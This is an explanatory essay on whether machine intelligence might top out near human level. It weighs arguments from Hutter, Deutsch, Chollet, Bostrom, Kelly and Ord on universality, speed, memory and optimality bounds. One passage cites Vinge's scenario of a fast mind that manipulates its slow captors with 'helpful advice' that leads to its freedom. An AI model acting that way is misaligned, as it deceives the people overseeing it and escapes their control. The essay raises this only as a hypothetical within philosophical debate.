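# Could human-level intelligence be a ceiling for machines, with speed as the main difference?

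## What a human-level ceiling would mean

A human-level ceiling is a hypothetical limit on what machines can do, at or only slightly above what the ablest people can do. If it exists, artificial intelligence (AI) could match the best mathematicians, engineers and strategists, but further progress would then make machines faster, cheaper and more numerous without making them much cleverer. The idea conflicts with an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent successor. The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). One way he left for opponents to resist the argument was to claim that people are already at the upper limit of intelligence.

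The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gave the clearest statement of what would follow. If intelligence has an upper bound, he wrote, then past that bound minds can differ only in speed and in the information they have to work with. His model is perfect play at chess: two programs that always find the best move play equally well, and all that remains to compare is how long each one takes. ("Past" is loose, since nothing gets past a bound. He means minds that have reached it.)

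Hutter also considered a society of software minds that runs far too fast for anyone to follow. If people are not much below the upper bound on intelligence, observers could record that society, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. If people are far below the bound, slowing the recording would presumably not help. Hutter thought it unlikely that people are close. He pointed out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster, and he saw no good argument for placing humans near the top of the scale, though he could not rule out that they are already "near-optimal goal achievers".

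### Three claims in one

A human-level ceiling would mean that machine intelligence has a limit, that the limit is near human intelligence, and that machines at the limit differ from people only in speed. Each claim can be true even if the next is false, as examples from games show.

In noughts and crosses, all three hold. A perfect strategy exists, any careful adult can learn it, and a computer can only play it faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. Hutter notes that this search is computationally out of reach, so programs can approach perfect play but not attain it. A program beat the world champion in the 1990s, and later programs have kept beating earlier ones, so the human champions were clearly far from perfect play.

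The easiest of these claims to defend is that some limit exists. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, published a short argument for it. The argument concerns a program's intelligence, speed included, divided by the number of operations the program performs each second. This ratio measures how much intelligence the program gets from each operation. If better algorithms could raise the ratio forever, a clerk shuffling cards by hand could eventually run a machine mind in real time, which is absurd. So the ratio has a maximum. The argument works equally well wherever that maximum lies, so it gives no reason to place it near human level.

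If machine intelligence had a ceiling near the human level, machines could still differ from people in more than speed. Hutter allows minds at the bound to differ in information as well. If one of two perfect card players can see an extra hand, she will win more often, though she reasons no better. A machine no cleverer than a good scientist, but able to draw on the contents of every journal in every field, would have the same kind of advantage. That advantage would depend on memory as well as speed, because a person given a few thousand years to read the same journals would have forgotten most of them by the end.

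### Speed, copies and capability

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He used *weak superhumanity* to mean a human-equivalent mind running at a higher speed, and he thought even this could be dangerous. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to freedom. *Strong superhumanity* would be more than a faster human mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

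The dog analogy separates capability (which problems a mind can solve, and how well, given unlimited time) from speed, but it is weaker as evidence about whether minds can be more capable than ours. A defender of the ceiling can accept the point about dogs and still argue that no further step like the one from dog to human is possible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a different distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines the third kind as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". A human-level ceiling would rule out quality superintelligence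 but allow the other two.

Bostrom did not expect such a division to last. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, he held that the three kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. With a ceiling, they would no longer share the same indirect reach, because no number of fast minds could build a cleverer one if none were possible.

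Greater speed and greater numbers also have different effects. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's estimate that an emulation (a brain simulated in software) sped up a million times would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A million copies at ordinary speed would put in the same number of hours but might get much less done. *Superintelligence 5* explains that someone has to divide the task into parts that can run in parallel, the copies lose effort in communicating, and no single line of thought moves any faster. For example, one person thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

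Hutter adds that if each mind's share of computing stays fixed, its intelligence stays bounded no matter how many minds there are. The group might still be cleverer than its members, as an ant colony seems to be, but he sees no clear link between how many people are involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Minds could become faster or more numerous without becoming more intelligent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) about recent models of AI systems improving their successors. Several of these models track how much AI labour a given amount of computing yields, so they describe an "efficiency explosion". A ceiling on capability would not rule out that kind of growth.

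Speed and capability are harder to separate when decisions have deadlines. Many algorithms give better answers the longer they run, so a faster machine facing the same deadline makes better decisions, and outside observers will call it more intelligent. Hutter considered an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It can think longer about each decision, so its decisions improve by the outside world's standards. But it also receives less new information per hour of its own experience, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about a fixed set of observations. He concluded that the boundary between speed and capability is hard to draw.

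Chalmers agreed in a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, and gave an example of why machines that are only faster could still be worrying. He imagined a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its algorithms were already close to the limit. He proposed separating gains in speed from gains from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them count as intelligence. The Foresight Institute's post offers a more practical criterion, which is that two people differ in capability if one passes a test that the other never will, no matter how much time he gets.

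### Which humans?

"Human level" has no settled meaning, so a ceiling at human level is also vague. Chalmers counts a system as human-level AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. He calls a system "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In his terms, a human-level ceiling would allow AI+ systems only slightly more intelligent than that person, and no AI++. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the best human brains as his standard. Others look beyond individuals. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* pointed out that present-day humanity is already superintelligent compared with any one of its members.

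What the ceiling would permit depends on whether "human-level" refers to one person or an organisation. If a machine could at most match one able physicist, ten thousand well-organised copies of it might still do what a great laboratory does. A ceiling at the level of the whole laboratory would let a single machine do what now takes thousands of people, which "human-level" describes poorly. The most useful reading compares one machine with the ablest people in each field, with no time limit for either.

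Even if human-level intelligence were a ceiling, machines would have to be compared with people skill by skill. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on the opening of Bostrom's book, points out that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, because machine abilities do not improve at the same rate. By the time its weakest skill caught up, the machine would look "very super-human". The notes also distinguish between a machine that matches a person at any cost and one that does so for a person's wage. The cheaper machine will change more jobs.

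AI in 2026 is uneven in just this way. A language model can write working code in dozens of programming languages, which hardly any programmer can do, but it learned to do so from vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it is still far behind a student at learning from few examples. Ord finds a similar mismatch in the *time horizon*, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system can complete with a given reliability. It has grown exponentially or faster. METR's present tasks run only to about 16 hours of human work, and Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would show no more than perfect reliability on one kind of routine computer work. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning as it works. A single score that passes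 the human level, or stalls just short of it, is therefore weak evidence about a general ceiling.

### Where progress could stop

Ord lists six points where a series of self-improving AI systems could level off. The reasons in the table are his, but how long each halt would last is inferred from them.

| Where progress stops | Why | How long the halt would last |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must run experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unbalanced game, and may face chaotic systems that it cannot predict | Permanently |
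| Resources | The solar system has one star, and growth beyond it is slow | For a very long time |
| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Until a different kind of hardware replaces silicon |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power | Until someone finds a better kind of algorithm |
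| Training data | Data on many domains are thin, especially where knowledge depends on context or resists being put into words | Until new data, or new ways of learning, fill the gap |
| Earlier stalls | The AI that starts the process has limitations of its own that halt the ascent | Until someone starts again from a different design |

Only the limits of intelligence itself would be strictly permanent, though resource limits would come close. The others would produce a plateau, a long halt that a later discovery could end. A plateau and a permanent limit might look identical for decades, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any single period of slow progress. Ord also distinguishes limits on the level AI reaches from limits on how quickly it can rise, such as a minimum time for building each new system. Limits of the second kind slow progress without lowering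 the level AI can eventually reach.

Chalmers made a similar distinction in 2010. People might be as intelligent as any system can be. They might be at a local maximum, with higher levels of intelligence possible but no easy path to them. Or higher intelligence might be possible, but people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He found none of these very plausible in advance. Only the first would be a ceiling in the full sense.

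None of the limits in Ord's list would stop machines at the human level in particular. The permanent ones come from logic and physics, and don't depend on how intelligent people are. Training data has the most obvious connection with people, since people wrote most of it, but engineers can work on a shortage of data. Showing that there is a permanent limit near the human level would require a further argument about the human mind itself. The boldest such argument is that a person with enough time and paper can already think anything that any mind could.

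## Whether any mind can think what any other can, given time and memory

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, has made the best-known case that no machine could think thoughts that people could not. He presented it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and repeated it in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software, and the hardware part is much stronger.

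The hardware half of the argument starts from universality, a computer's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A computer needs surprisingly little to be universal. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a short table of rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other if the other machine's rules were written on its tape. Anything that can carry out those few simple steps, and has somewhere to write, can therefore compute whatever any other computer can. With enough memory, a home computer from 1995 could run the software of a modern data centre, though it would take longer than a human lifetime to produce the result.

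Real machines only approximate a universal computer, because their memory is finite and they eventually break. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch pointed out that the computer he was speaking on still behaved exactly like a universal one within those limits.

Deutsch holds that a brain is a universal computer too, so people can run any program, limited only by speed and memory. He argues that people can extend both. Anyone who could build a computer that thinks faster than a brain would also have the technology to speed up brains. (The AI researcher François Chollet similarly thinks that tools can give people most of a machine's advantages.) Deutsch also argues that a device could replace a special organ for love or mathematical insight, if one existed. Such an organ would be a piece of brain that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with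 the rest, and the device could compute the same signals. Surgeons could fit the device to a person born without the organ.

The software half of the argument is needed because a laptop is also a universal computer, yet it doesn't do physics on its own. According to Deutsch, people are *universal explainers*. They notice a problem, guess at an explanation, then criticise and test the guess, and he holds that this process can explain anything that can be explained.

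The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that there may be aspects of reality that human brains cannot grasp, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies that if Rees means brains are too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means a deficiency that no added speed or memory could cure, then in Deutsch's view he is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained. Deutsch regards that as an appeal to the supernatural, no better founded than the Greek myths.

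For Deutsch, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can create explanations as a person does. It would be another universal explainer, with the same range as a person. He concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", and that progress can only make the existing kind of thinking faster and give it more working memory, so even in his view speed is not quite the only difference.

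### A theorem and a conjecture

Turing's result is mathematical, but the claim that people can explain anything explicable is a conjecture. Deutsch told Patel that it is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that anyone who thinks a problem is insoluble should be able to explain why, and he finds the explanations people have given bad.

Mathematicians do have good explanations of this sort, since they can prove that some statements are undecidable. Deutsch doesn't think this makes the laws of physics impossible to understand. If a law contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it as f(x) and learn a good deal about its properties, even though they couldn't calculate its values. They would still understand the law but be unable to make some predictions from it.

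The dilemma Deutsch poses for Rees leaves out a case, though his request for reasons is fair. Quantum theory is not supernatural, yet chimpanzees cannot understand it. Some other natural concept might likewise be beyond us but open to a mind organised differently. People who lacked that concept would see only some unsolved problems, which is what people see now. Nobody can point to an idea that people are unable to have, but we wouldn't expect anyone to, even if such ideas exist.

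Deutsch therefore needs the step from ape to human to have been the last of its kind. He thinks it was, because it was a jump to universality, and nothing can be more than universal. But he also guessed, in the interview, that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. Apes have far less memory, but people never use all of theirs at once. If he is right, the difference between apes and people is mostly software, and a difference in software can decide whether a mind is able to understand quantum theory at all. His argument thus relies heavily on universality. For speed and memory to be the only differences between people and any possible machine, it must be impossible to surpass human software in the same way.

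Patel argued that creativity might come in degrees. His example was a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a guess followed by a test. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, people may have a limited form too. Deutsch denied that the cat creates anything. He said that every wolf runs through forests where the trees are arranged in patterns it has never seen, and that its genes supply a program sophisticated enough to cope. He thinks the cat's leap is the same sort of behavior, whereas telling a story around a campfire is creative, even though it takes much less programming.

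Defenders of the universality view often draw on the theory of computation. A finite-state machine, whose memory has a fixed size, cannot check whether brackets match in expressions of arbitrary length. A Turing machine can, and nobody has found a physically possible machine that computes something a Turing machine cannot. On this view, people crossed a similar line when they acquired language and abstract symbols. Ants have not crossed it, because although an ant's nervous system might be universal as hardware, nobody can teach an ant to compute. Defenders hold that nothing surpasses the human brain in the way a Turing machine surpasses a finite-state machine.

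The analogy makes the claim clear, but "universal learner" has no agreed definition and no proof of what one can do, whereas Turing machines are exactly defined and there are proofs about what they can do. Strictly, a brain on its own also belongs in the lower class, because its memory has a fixed size. Defenders can move it into the higher class by adding unlimited paper, but then they have to explain how much a person gains from the paper.

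### One token by hand

Consider a person who tries to run a language model with a pencil. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Suppose it uses 50 billion parameters, the numbers fixed in training, for every token (its "active" parameters). Each of them enters into roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 10^11 operations. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds. At one operation a second, with no sleep and no mistakes, the person would need

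10^11 ÷ (3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 3,000 years

for a single token. An answer of 500 tokens, about a page, would take her one and a half million years. If she wrote the parameters out at 500 to a sheet, the stack of paper would be ten kilometres high. A computer that produces 50 tokens a second does the same arithmetic about five trillion times faster.

She differs from the machine only in speed, in the sense that she can perform every step of the procedure. But a task that takes a million years is impossible in practice, and a theory that counts her as the machine's equal uses "equal" in a way that few people would recognise. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short blog critique of Deutsch, compares his position to the claim that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable, when some are obviously far better than others.

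A more serious difficulty is that the woman could run any program by hand, given enough time and paper, even one as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse. Her ability to do so is therefore compatible with any level of machine intelligence, and is no evidence that machines will stop near the human level.

She also wouldn't understand what she was doing. After 3,000 years she would have one token and no idea why the model had produced it. In a famous thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything. The case against Deutsch needs only a weaker claim, that someone who carries out a program need not share whatever understanding the program has. A small child can apply the rules of logic to a string of symbols, one rule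 at a time, without knowing what the rules are for, and if she forgot one, she couldn't work it out again. Conversely, mathematicians understand a great deal about numbers far too large for anyone to calculate.

Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, and his argument addresses each in turn. The pencil-and-paper example supports only the part about computing. To support the part about explaining, writing things down would have to help a person understand them, and that depends on how much of what she writes she must hold in mind at once.

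### Working memory

People can hold only a handful of things in mind at once. A notebook can store many more, but its owner can relate only the few she has just read. If it lists forty items, she could eventually check all 780 pairs and 9,880 triples and still miss a pattern that appears only when all forty are considered together.

People usually get around the limits of working memory by compressing. A strong chess player sees one familiar formation where a beginner sees eight pawns, and a mathematician names a long construction and then treats it as a single object. Compression is powerful, and it is the best reply to the working-memory objection. It works well when a problem breaks into parts that affect each other only weakly, or when the whole follows some simple rule. No one knows whether everything worth understanding is like this. If some explanation could not be compressed enough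 to fit in human working memory, a mind with more working memory could grasp it and a person never could, however long she took, so the two would differ in capability and not only in speed.

Computer programs now predict a protein's shape well from its list of amino acids, which nobody can do by reading the list. This doesn't show that people are missing a concept, because biologists understand why proteins fold and only the calculation is beyond them. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), cites protein folding as a case where computers succeed in a closed domain, one with clean data or fixed rules. He allows that machines can find things in such domains that people cannot, because people lack the endurance, speed or calculating power. That is close to Deutsch's own description of the gap.

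Deutsch answers the working-memory objection by saying that working memory is memory, and people could add to it. This has some force, but it changes the claim. A person whose new memory worked as part of her brain might come to understand things that she could not explain to her former self, or to a neighbour without the added memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* concludes that such radical augmentation would replace human intelligence with a different kind. Nobody can yet augment a brain this way, and Patel doubted that it would be easy. Engineers can already add memory to a computer, so the argument compares machines that people can build to augmented people who do not exist.

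Accuracy raises a similar problem. Someone who makes a mistake in one step out of twenty will get through a hundred-step argument without error about 0.6% of the time. If she makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand, she will succeed about 90% of the time. Here extra time does help, because she can check her work, but she will find only the mistakes she can recognise.

### What people fail to learn

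If every healthy person is a universal explainer, then every healthy person should be able to learn quantum computing. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing an American survey of adult literacy in which between 21% and 24% of adults scored at the lowest level. Patel described these adults as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could really invent a quantum algorithm.

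Deutsch said that a group that large could not all have defective hardware, so the difference must be software. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. On his account, people who cannot read a licence are in a similar position to someone from another culture. They would have to acquire much more than one skill, including habits of thought that educated people take for granted, but nothing in their brains prevents them from doing so.

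Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power, which would explain why the same people do worse in tests and also take jobs that demand less thought. He added that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that adults might treat the twins alike because of some shared trait that nobody has measured. That is possible, but he could not name the trait, and he usually criticises explanations that rely on an unknown cause.

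Deutsch's position is hard to test because he can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of desire or the wrong culture. He holds that the differences are all software, which he accepts can be inherited, though he denies that this makes it unchangeable. Even if the differences are all software, people with equally fast brains and equally large memories can still differ, for their whole lives, in what they manage to understand, and nobody knows how to install the missing software. A machine with better software than people can acquire would have the same kind of advantage, and it might last as long.

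Critics also ask where universality begins. Deutsch grants that severe brain damage can take a person below the line, and that cases just above and just below it differ little. Critics can argue from this that universality may be a matter of degree, and that some mind could have more of it than we do. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a property that comes in degrees can still have a maximum. The bigger problem for defenders is that they have no independent way to tell that humans have reached that maximum.

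### "In every important sense"

Deutsch wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked that phrase in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He argued that even if human understanding has universal reach, people have plenty of shortcomings now, and an army of robots able to exterminate them would be unequal to them in one important sense. In the comments under the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), he remarked more bluntly that the same reasoning would prove he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since he too is a universal explainer.

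An anonymous commenter fairly objected that Deutsch had never said people could not be wiped out. The chess example still counts against drawing practical comfort from universality. Häggström could understand each of Carlsen's moves if he had long enough to study them, but he would still lose. Deutsch does seem to draw some comfort, since the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* introduces him as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. Even if AGIs and humans can think the same thoughts, that conclusion needs further argument about motives and power.

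Even Deutsch's followers expect extra computing power to matter. One of them, quoted in the same comment thread, wrote that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. That estimate is too low for work that cannot be divided among people.

Deutsch's claim of equality applies only to AGIs, which he regards as people. In Deutsch and Siskin's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he held that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and that an ordinary AI program is in a sense the opposite of an AGI. He accepts that a chess program can beat everyone. But he told Patel that such success would not carry over to the wider economy, where most value comes from new ideas, and that no program short of an AGI could have had the idea of the smartphone. Universality therefore sets no limit on how far a program that is not an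 AGI can outdo people at a particular task. Such a program could surpass people at one task after another, and Deutsch could still deny that it was a general intelligence.

Deutsch still holds this view. On 30 July 2026 he led a discussion titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" (LLMs are large language models) for TCS, a programme on technology, computation and superintelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that thinking is mainly choosing one's motivations, whereas a program turns prompts into output. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

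Such a machine would also test his theory to some extent, despite what he says about experiments. If he is right, physicists with enough time and whatever tools they needed would eventually understand its solution as well as the machine did. If they could check every line of the solution and still not see why it was true, Rees's suggestion would be much more plausible.

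## Whether intelligence has a maximum, and how near it people are

Deutsch placed people at the top because he thinks nothing can be more than universal. Another argument for a human-level ceiling is that some minds are better than others, as some chess players are, but people are already close to the best a mind can be. Supporting this argument requires a scale of intelligence with a maximum and a way to place people on it. Theorists have constructed such scales, but placing people on them is much harder.

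### Scoring an agent in every possible world

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, from a coin-tossing game to a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. An agent's intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted total of its expected rewards. A program that plays chess perfectly and can do nothing else earns rewards in very few environments,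 so it scores close to zero.

The weights add up to no more than 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so Υ cannot exceed 1. The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At every step it considers all the programs that could have produced what it has observed, gives shorter ones more weight by the same rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them. AIXI is the maximum almost by construction, because it maximises the same weighted average that defines intelligence.

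No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them would run forever. Real agents can only approximate it, as chess programs can only approximate perfect play. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. He adds that it would be easy to design a game too hard for a computer made from everything within reach. In a world with problems that hard, intelligence could have a maximum that never limits any real agent.

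The maximum also exists largely because of how intelligence is defined. If each task is scored from 0 to 1 and the scores are averaged, the scale stops at 1. The formula doesn't give people's position on that scale, and nobody can calculate it because K is uncomputable. Hutter suggested that people might be higher on the scale than they look, because behaviour once thought irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the person's goals. He still doubted that people were near the top.

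A team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London has built a more practical test on related mathematics. Some newer language models did worse on it than older ones. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless skill at finding the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. He says people are not superintelligent by this definition. That leaves open whether they fall short by a little or a lot.

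### Making the ball rounder

François Chollet comes closer than Hutter to claiming that people are near the maximum. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a 2026 post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and objects to treating it as unbounded, like height. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell reads Chollet as saying that human intelligence is already close to the bound.

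The ratio goes back to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the examples the system has learned from. *chollet general intelligence test*, a blog post about the definition, notes that under this definition, if two systems perform equally well on the same task, the one that started with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent.

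Chollet wanted a definition that distinguishes intelligence from skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a program, because its designers can give it almost any level of skill with enough training data. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, while professional players need less than ten. The program therefore learned at least 4,500 times less efficiently than they did, and players who lost to it at first could beat it after a few days of practice.

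Such a ratio plausibly has a maximum, because a given amount of evidence contains only so much information. Suppose someone has picked a whole number between 1 and 1,000 and will answer only yes or no. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining numbers, so nobody, however intelligent, can be sure of finding the number in fewer than ten questions. A person who halves the range each time needs at most ten, so a machine could do better only by playing faster.

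Most learning is harder than this, because the learner has to think of the possibilities as well as choose between them. A doctor with a puzzling patient would also like a test that rules out half the possible diagnoses, but the right diagnosis may not be on her list. Towell identifies *Solomonoff induction* as the theoretical optimum for this kind of learning. It considers every computable explanation of the evidence and favours the simplest. AIXI uses the same method to predict the results of its actions. Neither can be run, and nobody has measured how far people fall short of Solomonoff induction.

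Even if people were at the optimum, like a perfectly round ball in Chollet's analogy, that would limit only how much a machine could learn from each piece of evidence. Its capability would also depend on how much evidence it had. Suppose a doctor and a program learn equally well from each case, but she sees 100,000 patients in her career and the program learns from the records of 100 million. For a disease that affects one patient in 100,000, she will have seen about one case and the program about 1,000. Giving her longer to think about her one case would not make up for the other 999. Machines could therefore still solve problems that people can't, even with no time limit on either side.

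No tool can give one doctor the experience of a thousand careers, so Chollet's view that tools can give people most of a machine's advantages doesn't apply here. The doctor can use the program's diagnosis, but the capability is still the program's.

### Why shouldn't the limit be us?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, that intelligence probably isn't infinite, because no physical quantity is. He said people assume that its limit is as far above them as they are above ants, and he asked what evidence there was that "the limit is not us", or that it isn't just a short distance above us.

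His premise is shaky, since cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. But even if he is right that intelligence has a limit, his own examples suggest that the limit could be far above human level. Speed has a maximum, for instance, and light travels about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

The rest of Kelly's essay also makes it hard to believe that people are at the maximum. He holds that intelligence has many dimensions, that human minds occupy one corner of the space of possible minds, and that people will build machines with ways of thinking that no animal has. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. If each dimension has its own limit, people are plainly below some of those limits. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, and denies only that any single machine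 will do everything better. That claim is about how abilities combine, so it could be true even if machines' abilities went far beyond the human range.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence has no single dimension and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But it points out that animal intelligence has no single dimension either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. This comparison answers the objection that "smarter" is meaningless, but like the comparison with dogs, it can't show whether anything could be smarter than people. Without direct evidence, the fair response to Kelly is that a limit could be anywhere, and the human level is one of many possible places.

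### Near-optimal at what?

How close people are to the optimum depends on which problems count. According to the *no free lunch theorem*, all methods of learning do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. Suppose someone sees the binary digits 0, 0, 0, 0 and has to guess the next one. Of all the sequences that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1. If they are all equally likely, no method of guessing is better than any other, so guessing 0 makes sense only if patterns tend to continue.

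Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by giving simple environments more weight, but this also requires a choice. They measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language, and no language is obviously the right one. In a language with a built-in command for the rules of Go, programs for environments based on Go would be very short. Since each bit saved doubles the weight, saving 20 bits would make Go count about a million times more, and agents that were good at Go would score higher.

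Towell uses the theorem against Chollet. He argues that evolution shaped human minds for a particular mix of problems, such as keeping track of a small social group or combining a few steps in the use of a tool. People may be close to optimal for problems like these, but he says the theorem guarantees that they are far from optimal for other kinds.

The no-free-lunch theorem can't show that people are far from optimal at any real problem. It concerns an average over all possible problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern to find. Real-world problems share a great deal of structure, and one learner can be better than another at every one of them. The theorem does show that "near-optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the problems, and Chollet's case that people are near the optimum rests on a narrow set of reasoning tasks.

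Kelly makes a similar point with an engineering maxim that a tool which does everything can't beat specialised tools at their own jobs. This matters less for software than for a physical tool like a pocket knife, because a machine with enough memory can hold a thousand specialised programs and run whichever one it needs. Recognising which program suits each problem may be difficult, but the machine wouldn't have to be bad at one task to be good at another.

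### The last hundredth

Improvements near the optimum can matter a great deal in a contest, although Chollet's ball comparison suggests that they hardly matter. Hutter imagined a society of agents that were all close to AIXI, and suggested that a tiny lead on the Υ scale might decide which of them survived or gained power. He compared this to sports in which a split second separates the winner from the rest, but admitted that the analogy was weak.

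Business offers a better one. Suppose two construction firms bid for the same contracts, and one estimates its costs slightly more accurately. It will win most of the contracts worth having, and the other will mostly win the ones for which it has bid too low. After a few years the second firm could be bankrupt, although its estimates were nearly as good.

Whether an improvement looks small also depends on the scale. Hutter considered a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score grows without limit as I approaches 1. The program's play is the same on both scales. Hutter found the first scale more natural, since a program that scores 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one that scores 0.5.

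But the second scale has a practical meaning in some cases. If I is the share of tasks that a system gets right, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks it takes to reach the first failure. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes failures ten times rarer. Ord notes that if a system's reliability reaches 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, though nothing extraordinary has happened. He calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measurement.

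Ord also gives the example of Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Researchers who describe progress in computer chess as linear could just as accurately call it exponential.

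People who expect enormous gains from AI also rely on a choice of scale. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that this makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has established. The same objection applies to Chollet's claim that the remaining improvements are marginal. It is safer to compare which of two systems is better at a task and what it can do with that advantage, because neither depends on the scale.

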